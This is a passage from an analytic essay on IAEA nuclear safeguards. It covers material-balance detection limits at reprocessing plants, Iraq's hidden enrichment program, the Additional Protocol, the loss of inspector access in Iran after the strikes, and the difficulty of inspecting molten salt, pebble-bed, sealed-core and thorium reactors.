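An operator who diverted 80 kilograms could still expect to go unnoticed fairly often, because the inspectors have to avoid false alarms too. Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 80 kilograms. If inspectors are willing to raise a false alarm in only 5% of honest years, they must set the alarm at $1.645\sigma$, or about 132 kilograms. A loss of exactly that size would trigger it only half the time, since the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection,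 the loss has to lie another $1.645\sigma$ above the alarm level:

$$L = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma = 3.29 \times 80 \approx 263 \text{ kilograms}$$

This is about 33 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. If the operator diverted one, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. To detect that loss with 95% confidence, inspectors would need to reduce the measurement error to about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03% of throughput. That is less than a thirtieth of the error the IAEA expects.

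One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often. In a month the same plant separates about 667 kilograms, so a 1% measurement error is 6.7 kilograms. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of detecting an abrupt diversion of about 22 kilograms during that month, which is less than three significant quantities. They would also learn of it within weeks instead of after the end of the year. The real gain is smaller, because each extra balance requires an estimate of the plutonium still moving through the pipes and tanks, and that estimate has its own error.

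Monthly balances do less against someone who takes a little at a time. If the twelve monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error for the year is

$$\sqrt{12} \times 6.7 \approx 23 \text{ kilograms}$$

The smallest loss that inspectors could detect over a year with 95% confidence is then about 76 kilograms, still more than nine significant quantities. If the errors have a common cause, such as a scale that always reads 1% low, they don't cancel, and the yearly error stays at 80 kilograms no matter how often the operator calculates a material balance.

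Inspectors therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on subtracting large numbers. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant moves through heavily shielded cells with few exits. Cameras and radiation detectors can monitor those exits, while instruments continuously record the level in each tank. To steal plutonium, an operator would have to move it past the detectors or tamper with them, and either could leave a trace even if the amount were too small to appear in the yearly balance. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) describes two such arrangements: a laboratory at Rokkasho that Japan and the IAEA run together, and automatic measuring systems for a nearby fuel plant that transmit data remotely.

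Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as complementary measures. At a large reprocessing plant, their roles are closer to the reverse. The material balance sets an upper limit on how much plutonium could have disappeared, but most of the assurance that nobody took 8 kilograms comes from watching the routes out. So even plutonium, about as measurable a target as any regime has found, can be measured precisely enough only in some places. The problem is confined to plants that handle large amounts in bulk, which are a minority of the sites inspectors visit.

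### The count for 2025

The IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 191 states in 2025 and took nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua. Madden reports in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* that the agency was applying safeguards in 192 states by July 2026. An IAEA summary for 2020 put the material under safeguards at 221,432 significant quantities. Most of this is plutonium inside spent fuel.

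The IAEA's yearly conclusions vary in strength. If a state has only the basic agreement, the IAEA can conclude that the material the state declared remained in peaceful activities. To extend that conclusion to all nuclear material in the country, the IAEA must also be satisfied that nothing is undeclared. For that it needs the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement drawn up after inspectors missed a secret weapons program in Iraq. Of the 138 states that had both agreements in force in 2025, 75 received this "broader conclusion", according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The IAEA was still evaluating the other 63, according to the European Union.

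The IAEA draws no conclusion for some states. It reports that in mid-2025, thirteen states still had an old version of a protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material. This version suspends both the duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to make checks, so inspectors have nothing to verify.

The gap in Iran is more serious. The IAEA's director general told its Board in June 2026 that inspectors had not had access to the bombed Iranian facilities for almost a year and had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there (IAEA, 2026). That material includes 440 kilograms of high enriched uranium. At about 60% enrichment, it contains some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. In a July 2025 letter, the IAEA had reminded Iran that its goal is to detect the diversion of even one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). Without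 access, the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the material Iran had declared at several of its facilities.

If inspectors could reach the uranium, they could weigh and analyze it as easily as before the attacks. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under threat of military attack, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also reaffirmed its commitment to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed.

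## New enrichment methods and undeclared plants

A nuclear material balance starts from what the state has declared. If the records list 300 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 300, the declaration is correct. It is still incomplete if it leaves out a second store or a whole plant. The IAEA has to check both correctness and completeness, as it calls them. Accounting can establish correctness, but it gives little evidence of completeness because undeclared material never enters the books. An inspectorate for AI chips would have the same trouble with unreported chips.

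The model safeguards agreement of 1972 covers "all" nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, so the inspectors' task always formally included checking that states' declarations were complete. Until 1991, however, inspectors spent nearly all their time at declared sites.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Its declared material was mostly research reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear center near Baghdad, and some of it was highly enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they checked the fuel again and found it all in place.

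Meanwhile, Iraq had spent most of a decade on a secret enrichment program. Its main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and it was building a second at Ash Sharqat. Neither site was on the inspectors' list. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, which sends electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, where the heavier isotope follows a slightly wider curve. The United States had used it at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, dropped it because it was expensive to run, and later published much of the research. Foreign analysts who worried about Iraq mostly looked for centrifuges, which Iraq was also trying to build. Few expected a country to revive a method its inventors had abandoned, but a state that wants secrecy more than cheap fuel chooses technology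 for different reasons than a power company does.

The program was discovered only because Iraq lost a war. In April 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA the right to inspect anywhere in the country. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying large magnet parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted in July that the program existed. By then the program had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium, far too little for a bomb.

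Iraq got some of its uranium from its own phosphate ore, which it processed at Al-Qaim. The model agreement exempts mining and ore processing, so even accurate accounts would not have shown inspectors how much uranium Iraq was extracting there.

The Iraqi case supports the choice of target, because every method Iraq tried was meant to produce enriched uranium, which the 1956 definition covered however it was made. The failure was in measurability, because inspectors could weigh uranium accurately but only at sites Iraq had declared.

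Routine inspections did constrain Iraq somewhat. In 1995 Iraq disclosed that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash program to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build a single bomb. It would have had to do most of this between two inspections. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the attempt.

### Plants that are easier to hide

Iraq's plants were large industrial sites that satellites could see, but analysts did not understand what they were for. The enrichment methods that spread afterward need much less space and power.

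The American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, finished in 1945, was a U-shaped building about half a mile long. Each stage of a diffusion plant enriches the gas so slightly that reaching weapons grade takes thousands of stages, all with pumps that run constantly. France's diffusion plant at Tricastin, which closed in 2012, drew nearly 3,000 megawatts at full load, roughly the output of three of the reactors next to it.

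The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. Starting from natural uranium, one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. If a method uses $e$ kilowatt-hours per SWU, a plant that makes one significant quantity a year needs an average power of

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times e}{8{,}760} \text{ kilowatts}$$

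where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, which gives 1.4 megawatts. In practice a diffusion plant would be much bigger than this, because its builder needs all the stages however little the plant produces. Modern centrifuges use about 50, which gives 29 kilowatts, about the average consumption of two dozen American homes. A satellite that measures heat, or an analyst who studies power lines, has little chance of picking out a load of that size.

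Centrifuge plants also fit underground. Iran built one at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. The United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly in September 2009, after their intelligence services had found it. In November 2010, North Korea showed an American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall that its officials said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, a nuclear site that satellites had photographed for decades.

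R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that simple centrifuges had undermined governments' decades-long effort to prevent proliferation by withholding equipment, special materials and know-how. He argued that this approach could work while enrichment required an enormous industrial effort. Around 1960, however, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe used a small team and modest equipment at the University of Virginia to rebuild a centrifuge he had helped develop as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. Kemp reviewed the early history of other national programs and concluded that many states, including developing ones, could now make such centrifuges without importing anything that export controls would stop. Since a plant using them would also be hard to detect, he thought governments should pay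 more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

The states that have caused most alarm, Iran and Libya, bought centrifuge designs and parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, rather than following the route Kemp described. Iran made its first purchases in the late 1980s but began enriching uranium at Natanz only in 2006. Libya gave up its program in 2003 without ever getting a plant running. These cases suggest that building centrifuges is harder, at least for badly organized programs, than Kemp's history implies. Export controls also failed to stop either country from obtaining the equipment. It seems that the controls delay a program, sometimes by many years, but that a competent state could get around them.

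Kemp's argument about excludability applies much more to machines than to uranium. A state that builds its own centrifuges still needs uranium to feed them, and it still produces material that the IAEA counts. But if suppliers cannot withhold the machines, more depends on inspectors finding a plant before it has made enough material for a weapon.

### Laser enrichment in 2026

Laser enrichment may make this harder. It uses light of a precisely chosen wavelength to add energy to atoms or molecules that contain one isotope, leaving the others mostly unaffected, so that the plant can separate the two groups. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026), supporters expect it to use less energy and cost less to build than centrifuges.

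The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed such a plant on 30 November 2026. Its developer, Global Laser Enrichment, wants to build it at Paducah, Kentucky, where the last American diffusion plant shut down in 2013. The plant would recover more uranium-235 from depleted uranium left over from past enrichment. World Nuclear News gives the licensed capacity as up to 6 million SWU a year, with enrichment of up to 8%. The 5,000 SWU estimated above is less than a thousandth of that capacity, so a secret plant could be tiny by commercial standards.

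Nobody has yet shown that laser enrichment works commercially. Global Laser Enrichment has completed a large demonstration and reached level 6 of 9 on the technology readiness scale, which roughly means that a prototype has worked under realistic conditions. It is now working on level 7. The company has started preparing the site for a commercial plant but has not made a final decision to invest. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, puts the cost at $1.76 billion and gives 2030 as the target for commercial production. The NRC (2026) calls the plant the world's first commercial laser enrichment facility. It had licensed another in North Carolina in 2012, but the developer never built it.

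Physicists warned of hidden laser plants before that earlier license. In 2010 the American Physical Society, the main US association of physicists, petitioned the NRC to require anyone applying to build an enrichment plant to assess the proliferation risk. The NRC rejected the petition in 2013. It is still uncertain how small or inconspicuous a working laser plant could be, because much of the technology is secret and no commercial plant exists.

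### The Additional Protocol

Governments responded to Iraq by giving inspectors more kinds of evidence. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it has to describe much more than its nuclear material:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material
- uranium mines and ore processing plants
- every building on a nuclear site, including those with no nuclear purpose
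- factories that make certain items, such as centrifuge rotors
- exports of listed nuclear equipment, every three months, with imports on request

Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. The IAEA is not allowed to check everything "mechanistically or systematically", and the state can shield commercial secrets. Under the protocol, inspectors could have visited the hidden research buildings at Tuwaitha on the same day as the reactors.

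During a visit, inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth and send it to a laboratory. Enrichment plants leak tiny particles that settle on floors and equipment, and cleaning rarely removes them all. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimeter across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram, but it contains about ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a laboratory to measure the proportions of the isotopes. If a plant has declared enrichment only to 5% and the uranium in a particle is 60% uranium-235, the operator has to explain where the particle came from.

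Such evidence had already exposed one false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. One isotope in separated plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples from North Korea pointed to several operations over about three years. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

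However, inspectors can't tell from a particle who made it. When they found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran replied that the particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts. The IAEA's later analysis largely supported this explanation, and so confirmed that Iran had bought used equipment from abroad.

The protocol can also lead a state to reveal activities it would otherwise keep secret. South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, the country disclosed that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000 without telling the IAEA. The quantity was trivial, but no accounting system or satellite would have found the experiment.

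The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images, without needing any state's permission, and its analysts combine them with declarations, trade data and inspection results to evaluate each state as a whole. As part of this work, they use a model of an undeclared facility to estimate how fast a given state could build one in secret. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the IAEA define the model, which includes standard times for processing one significant quantity and a list of the equipment and industry that such a plant would require.

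Nobody can prove that a country has no hidden plant, but a search that finds nothing makes one less likely. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden plant before the search and $d$ the chance that the search would find the plant if there were one. If the search turns up nothing, the probability falls to

$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose analysts put the probability that an undeclared plant exists at 10%. If a search finds nothing, that probability falls only to about 8% when the search had a 20% chance of detecting such a plant, but to about 3% when it had a 70% chance. These figures are illustrative, but they show why inspectors value access to places where they expect to find nothing.

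None of this changed the target, because the protocol keeps the 1956 Statute's definition of nuclear material. Inspectors look at rotor factories only because rotors are used to enrich uranium. But the protocol also depends on two lists that are tied much more closely to current technology. One names 15 kinds of manufacturing and related activity, seven of which concern enrichment, such as making centrifuge parts, laser systems and electromagnetic separators. The other names equipment whose export a state must report, and follows a list drawn up by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a separate list of goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

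Lists like these need regular revision, so the protocol lets the Board of Governors amend both of them on the advice of experts. A change takes effect four months later, with no new ratification. The pacing objection therefore applies to part of the nuclear regime. A definition from 1956 still covers a laser plant licensed in 2026, but to find a secret one, inspectors have to know what laser equipment looks like and who is buying it.

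Adopting the protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, it was in force in 144 states by mid-2025, and 47 others with safeguards agreements, including Iran, had yet to bring it into force.

### Iran after the strikes

Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally until 2006, and again from 2016 under a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. After that, inspectors could no longer make short-notice visits to undeclared places and lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June.

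Iran also stopped following a revised rule on when states must tell the IAEA about new plants. The original rule normally required a state to send the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The revised rule requires this information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran went back to the original, but the IAEA considers the revised rule legally binding and says Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities that does not follow it.

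So by early 2021 the IAEA had lost much of its evidence about whether Iran had declared everything, though it could still check the declared uranium, which was becoming more dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* recounts that in late 2024 Iran announced it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, in retaliation for an IAEA Board resolution against it. No other state without nuclear weapons has accumulated uranium enriched to that level. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

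When the attacks started, Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium by the IAEA's estimate, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% stock and estimated the rest from operating records. This was about as good a count as safeguards can provide. It became less useful over time because nobody outside Iran could say where the uranium was. The Arms Control Association notes that as the attacks began, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its material and equipment and would explain them later.

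Inspectors regained access to the undamaged sites for a time, and IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that they had visited many of them. On 20 November, after a new Board resolution, Iran ended the agreement that had allowed these visits. Inspections stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power plant. A deal between the United States and Iran in June did not change this. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, the head of the IAEA said that the deal required access, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until the two sides reached a final agreement. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that in September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time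 in 20 years.

Besides the missing stock, the IAEA's latest report, from 13 November 2026, raises a problem of completeness over an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, where the IAEA thinks much of the uranium enriched to 60% is.

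Each of these unknowns makes the others worse. Uranium at 60% has already undergone most of the enrichment needed for weapons-grade material, so a small plant could complete the rest. The IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in 2021 it lost the ability to monitor the workshops that make them. Iran could therefore have the material, the centrifuges and a site for them, and inspectors would be unable to confirm any of the three. This is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran denies wanting one.

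Satellite images have provided only indirect clues. Early in 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked to inspect them, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. A few trucks could move the whole 60% stock, even though operators have to divide it among many containers to prevent a chain reaction. As solid uranium hexafluoride, it weighs about 650 kilograms and has a volume of about 130 liters, less than a full bathtub.

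The failure in Iran is therefore mostly one of access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments that pressed Iran at the Board's November meeting quoted the IAEA's head as saying that no technical reason keeps inspectors out. Iran's reasons are political and military. It objects to the threat of further attacks and to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its program, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). A state whose inspected sites have been bombed may well fear that inspectors' findings will help someone choose the next targets, and a different definition of nuclear material would not ease that fear.

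But the target also contributed to the problem. Enriched uranium is so compact that outsiders need to be on site to measure it accurately, and can hardly measure it at all from elsewhere. A diffusion plant would have remained visible to satellites throughout every diplomatic crisis.

If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kilograms of uranium, the shortfall would be hard to explain, because some of it may be buried under collapsed tunnels or have escaped from damaged containers. Inspectors would also have to work out how many centrifuges Iran has made since 2021, largely from Iran's own records.

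## Reactors and fuels that are hard to count

Most power reactors that IAEA inspectors visit are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. They are easy to inspect because even a large one holds only about 190 fuel assemblies, each about four meters long and weighing more than half a ton. Every year or two the operator opens the core and replaces about a third of them. *Molten Salt Reactor Safeguards* (McComb, 2025) describes the IAEA's routine, in which inspectors count and identify the fresh assemblies, keep the closed reactor under surveillance, count again while the core is open, and verify the spent fuel once it has left the core.

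The operator calculates the plutonium in each spent assembly rather than measuring it, and records the figure, typically about 5 kilograms, beside the serial number. The calculation may be off by a few percent, but this doesn't matter while the assembly stays in one piece. The books list the same figure when the assembly leaves the core and when inspectors find it in the pond, so the difference is zero whatever the true amount. Inspectors only have to check that no four-meter-long assembly is missing.

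Errors in measuring liquids and powders have so far mattered mainly at reprocessing and fuel plants, but several new designs would bring the problem into the reactor itself. In *Safeguards by design*, Whitlock, Newton and Lee count almost a hundred designs for small modular reactors, compact units that companies hope to build largely in factories. They note that, for inspectors, reactors have changed little in the half century the IAEA has safeguarded them.

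All these designs run on uranium, plutonium or thorium, so the 1956 definition already covers their fuel. It is less certain that the fuel can be measured, because that depends on its form as well as on the material itself.

### Molten salt and pyroprocessing

In a liquid-fueled molten salt reactor, the uranium is dissolved in hot salt that circulates through the core, so there are no fuel assemblies to count. The operator can add fuel while the reactor runs, and some designs make or reprocess fuel on the same site. Some salt stays in the tanks and pipes after the operator drains them.

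Inspectors at a reprocessing plant can sample a tank whose contents are not changing. In a molten salt reactor, neutrons are constantly making plutonium and destroying it, so the material balance needs a figure for net production since the last count, and that figure comes from a computer model. Suppose the salt holds 400 kilograms of plutonium at the start of a year and 600 at the end, each measured to within 1%, and the model puts net production at 200 kilograms, to within 5%. If the errors are independent, the combined error is

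$$\sqrt{4^2 + 6^2 + 10^2} \approx 12.3 \text{ kilograms}$$

By the test applied earlier to Rokkasho, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 41 kilograms, or five significant quantities. These figures are illustrative, and a 1% error is probably optimistic for measurements of hot, corrosive, intensely radioactive salt. Even if the measurements at both ends were perfect, the error in the model alone would hide a loss of several significant quantities.

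According to Hogue (2025), in *Multi-Physics Code Prediction of Nuclear Material Quantities for Advanced Reactor Safeguards*, the practical difficulty for inspectors is deciding whether a gap between the model and the measurement comes from ordinary uncertainty or from diversion. Better data on nuclear properties, such as how readily each isotope absorbs neutrons, would narrow the gap. But researchers struggle to decide which data to improve first, because designers have not settled between uranium and thorium, chloride and fluoride salts, or fast and slow neutrons.

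The material can also end up in unexpected places. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small molten salt reactor from 1965 to 1969 and left the fuel salt in its drain tanks. In 1994 the laboratory found that radiation had slowly turned some of the uranium into a gas and that several kilograms had moved into the piping and a charcoal filter. An inspector who assumed that all the uranium was still in the salt would have been wrong, even though none had been stolen.

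The main proposal is to monitor the process continuously instead of relying on occasional inventories. Instruments would track the molten salt's level, flow, temperature and radiation, and software would compare the readings with what the declared operation should produce. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”*, expects molten salt reactors to need near-real-time accounting, as some fuel plants do. He adds that the IAEA has no direct experience with such reactors, although its work at reprocessing plants is similar.

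These methods are immature. Hogue rates many of the systems for measuring nuclear material in molten salt as low in technical readiness. In January 2026 the IAEA still listed process monitoring for reactors with liquid or pebble fuel among the capabilities for which it needed outside support. The American Nuclear Society (2026) scheduled an August session that included a paper by Hogue and two Oak Ridge colleagues proposing a way to develop an accounting approach for liquid-fueled reactors.

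Molten salt reactors may be built before the IAEA has worked out how to inspect them. In September 2024, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit for a molten salt research reactor at Abilene Christian University in Texas. The United States can run it without an IAEA inspection method because a recognized nuclear power chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection. A country without nuclear weapons that bought a similar reactor would need a method by the time the fuel arrived.

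Pyroprocessing, a way of reprocessing spent fuel, uses molten salt too. Operators chop up the fuel, put it in a metal basket and lower the basket into salt at about 500°C. An electric current carries most of the uranium to one electrode, and the plutonium and other heavy elements later collect at another.

A pyroprocessing plant has no equivalent of the tank in which a conventional plant measures its dissolved fuel. The fuel dissolves gradually into salt that already contains plutonium from earlier batches, so no batch is ever isolated in a uniform liquid. The material balance therefore has to start from the operator's calculation of what the spent fuel contained, and overestimates in such calculations contributed to the shortfall at Tokai.

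One proposed substitute relies on curium, a by-product that emits most of the neutrons coming from typical spent fuel once it has cooled for a few years. Inspectors would count neutrons to find the mass of curium and multiply it by the ratio of plutonium to curium in the fuel:

$$m_{\text{Pu}} = m_{\text{Cm}} \times \left(\frac{\text{Pu}}{\text{Cm}}\right)$$

This method works only if inspectors know the ratio and the two elements stay together throughout the process. The ratio varies even along a single rod, because the ends are exposed to fewer neutrons than the middle. If a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the ratio is off by 5%, the estimate is off by 50 kilograms, or about six significant quantities.

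American researchers have used pyroprocessing to treat spent fuel in Idaho since the 1990s, so the process is fairly well understood. International inspection of it is much less developed. Findlay reports that the IAEA is preparing an approach to inspecting it in case South Korea revives its long-standing interest in the technology.

### Pebbles and sealed cores

A pebble-bed reactor uses graphite balls, called pebbles, about six centimeters across, each containing thousands of coated grains of uranium. The pebbles sink slowly through the core and come out at the bottom, where instruments measure how much fuel each has used. The operator sends most of them back to the top. China's HTR-PM plant, which entered commercial operation in December 2023, has two reactors with roughly 420,000 pebbles in each.

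Inspectors cannot read a serial number on every pebble or open the core to count them, but they can seal the drums of fresh pebbles and the canisters of spent ones, and rely on automatic counters in between. The IAEA has some experience of this from two German reactors, now closed, and from working with China.

Counting errors matter less than the number of pebbles suggests, because each pebble contains so little nuclear material. A fresh pebble in the Chinese design holds about 7 grams of uranium, and a spent one holds roughly a tenth of a gram of plutonium. Collecting 8 kilograms of plutonium would take about 80,000 spent pebbles, weighing about 16 tons. That is more than half of what one reactor discharges in a year, and a counter that missed one pebble in a thousand would still detect the loss. These figures suggest that pebble beds are much easier to safeguard than molten salt reactors,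 although Findlay groups the two together as designs that may need continuous monitoring.

An operator could also add pebbles of natural uranium, run them through the core once and take them out. A short stay in a reactor yields plutonium better suited to weapons than a long stay does. The pebble count might still look right, so the instruments would have to recognize unusual pebbles as well as count them.

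Sealed cores pose nearly the opposite problem, since the fuel stays in one place but inspectors can't see it. Some designs would run for ten years or more without refueling, according to *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, a project description from the Belgian nuclear research center SCK CEN. Findlay mentions designs that would run for 30. Many start with uranium enriched to just under 20%. The IAEA built its methods largely around reactors that are opened every year or two, when inspectors can check the fuel and fill any gaps in their knowledge.

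A closed core has an advantage, because an operator who never opens the reactor has few opportunities to remove fuel. But inspectors then have to rely on seals and sensors for much longer. If there is a 2% chance each year that a seal or camera fails in a way that breaks continuity of knowledge, the chance of an unbroken record is

$$0.98^2 \approx 96\% \quad \text{over two years, and} \quad 0.98^{20} \approx 67\% \quad \text{over twenty}$$

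The 2% is only an example. Inspectors can repair a break at a light-water reactor during the next refueling. At a sealed reactor, they might have to wait a decade or find a way to check the fuel through the closed vessel.

Inspectors might monitor a reactor by detecting antineutrinos, particles that it emits in enormous numbers while running and that no shielding can stop. Their number follows the reactor's power, and their energies shift as plutonium builds up. Physicists first monitored a power reactor this way in the 1980s, but the detectors are bulky and the IAEA does not use them routinely. A simpler check is to measure the heat and electricity a reactor produces. If a core has delivered more energy than its operator declared, its composition differs from the one in the operator's records. Whitlock and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to measure every output of a reactor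 that also heats homes or desalinates water.

Factory fueling moves part of the inspection to another country. If a manufacturer in a nuclear-armed state loads and seals the core, inspectors need to verify it there, under a safeguards agreement very different from the buyer's. Some developers also want to put reactors on barges or trucks. The IAEA has started the "Safeguards for Nuclear on the Move" initiative to develop ways to track material in transit and reactors at sea.

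Finland and Sweden plan to put spent fuel in canisters and bury it deep underground. As with a sealed core, inspectors won't be able to measure the fuel, but in this case the loss of access is permanent. The last check before burial therefore has to be reliable. Afterward, inspectors can only watch for digging, and Findlay mentions seismic sensors as one possible way to do so.

### Thorium

In a reactor, thorium turns first into protactinium-233 and then into fissile uranium-233. Findlay cites a King's College London study that found no experience of handling uranium-233 in the civilian fuel cycle. That is nearly right, although the Shippingport power reactor in Pennsylvania ran on thorium and uranium-233 from 1977 to 1982.

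The law covered this fuel long before suitable measuring instruments existed. The 1956 definition names uranium-233, and according to Hogue's summary of the reporting rules, states must account for uranium-233 in grams and thorium in kilograms.

Inspectors often identify uranium by the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits, and they measure plutonium partly by the neutrons it emits spontaneously. Uranium-233 emits few spontaneous neutrons. It usually comes with a little uranium-232, whose decay products emit very penetrating gamma rays. These rays make stolen material easier to detect and more dangerous to handle, but they can also mask the weaker signals that inspectors want to measure. Inspectors cannot simply use the strong rays to measure how much uranium-233 is present, because the proportion of uranium-232 varies with the fuel's history.

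A thorium-fueled molten salt reactor would combine two of these problems. Its operator could chemically remove protactinium from the salt and let it decay elsewhere. Half of the protactinium turns into uranium-233 in about 27 days, and almost all of it does within six months. If the operator separates the protactinium carefully, the resulting uranium contains very little uranium-232 and so lacks much of the radiation that might reveal it. Inspectors would have to watch the chemical equipment beside the reactor as well as the fuel. Protactinium is not on the Statute's list, but uranium-233 is, so the definition has no real gap as long as inspectors can follow the material before it decays.

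### Safeguards by design

The IAEA has already had to change how it counts reactor fuel once. Canadian CANDU reactors refuel while running, so inspectors never get to count the fuel in an open core. From the late 1970s, with Canadian support, engineers developed monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and counters that record each bundle on its way to the spent fuel pond. Both became part of the standard reactor design, and the definition of nuclear material did not need to change.

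Engineers now call this approach safeguards by design. A designer who leaves room for cameras, seals and sensor cables can avoid an expensive refit later. In a molten salt reactor, the layout may determine whether anyone can measure the fuel at all. The IAEA and Japan took a similar approach at Rokkasho, starting work on inspection methods in the late 1980s, while the plant was still being planned.

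Mayhew (2024), in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, stresses that the IAEA can encourage safeguards by design but not require it. Whitlock and colleagues, who work at the IAEA, give several reasons why designers neglect it. Many designers are small, new companies in nuclear-armed states, where civilian reactors mostly operate without IAEA inspection. They care first about safety and cost, and they are reluctant to share commercial secrets. The IAEA worries about seeming to favor one competitor, and it has no engineering standard for designers to follow.

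Whitlock and colleagues suggest that countries buying reactors could apply more pressure by including safeguards in their specifications. The IAEA also began a program in 2018 to work with designers through their governments. Nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had joined by the time of their paper. The goal is to write a technical report with the designer of each type of reactor, which the IAEA could use to develop an inspection plan.

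At the IAEA's safeguards symposium in November 2026, the head of its safeguards department cited closer collaboration with industry on design as one of the main advances since 2022, according to Xinhua. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026), the meeting's program, lists novel reactors first among its topics. Unlike in the CANDU work, the IAEA now has to deal with many designs at once, and it may have less time for each. Reactor projects used to take a decade or more, which gave inspectors time to prepare after a state announced its plans, but small reactors may take much less time.

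### The cost of a nuclear expansion

By late 2024, 31 countries had pledged to work toward tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Findlay doubts they will succeed, and thinks the IAEA can handle the large reactors already under construction. He expects this construction to add about 20 large plants in countries without nuclear weapons by the early 2030s, plus seven in India. Almost all are light-water reactors of familiar types, and they will start up gradually. Much of the other construction is in nuclear-armed states, where the IAEA has fewer duties.

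Small reactors could require much more inspection work for the same amount of electricity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor has one core at one site, while twenty 50-megawatt reactors might be at twenty remote sites, some without permanent staff to let an inspector in. If 300 small reactors in countries without nuclear weapons each needed two visits a year, that would add 600 visits, equal to a fifth of the IAEA's total in 2025. But smaller cores contain less fuel and take less time to check, and remote monitoring could replace some visits. Findlay writes that even IAEA staff cannot reliably estimate the total cost.

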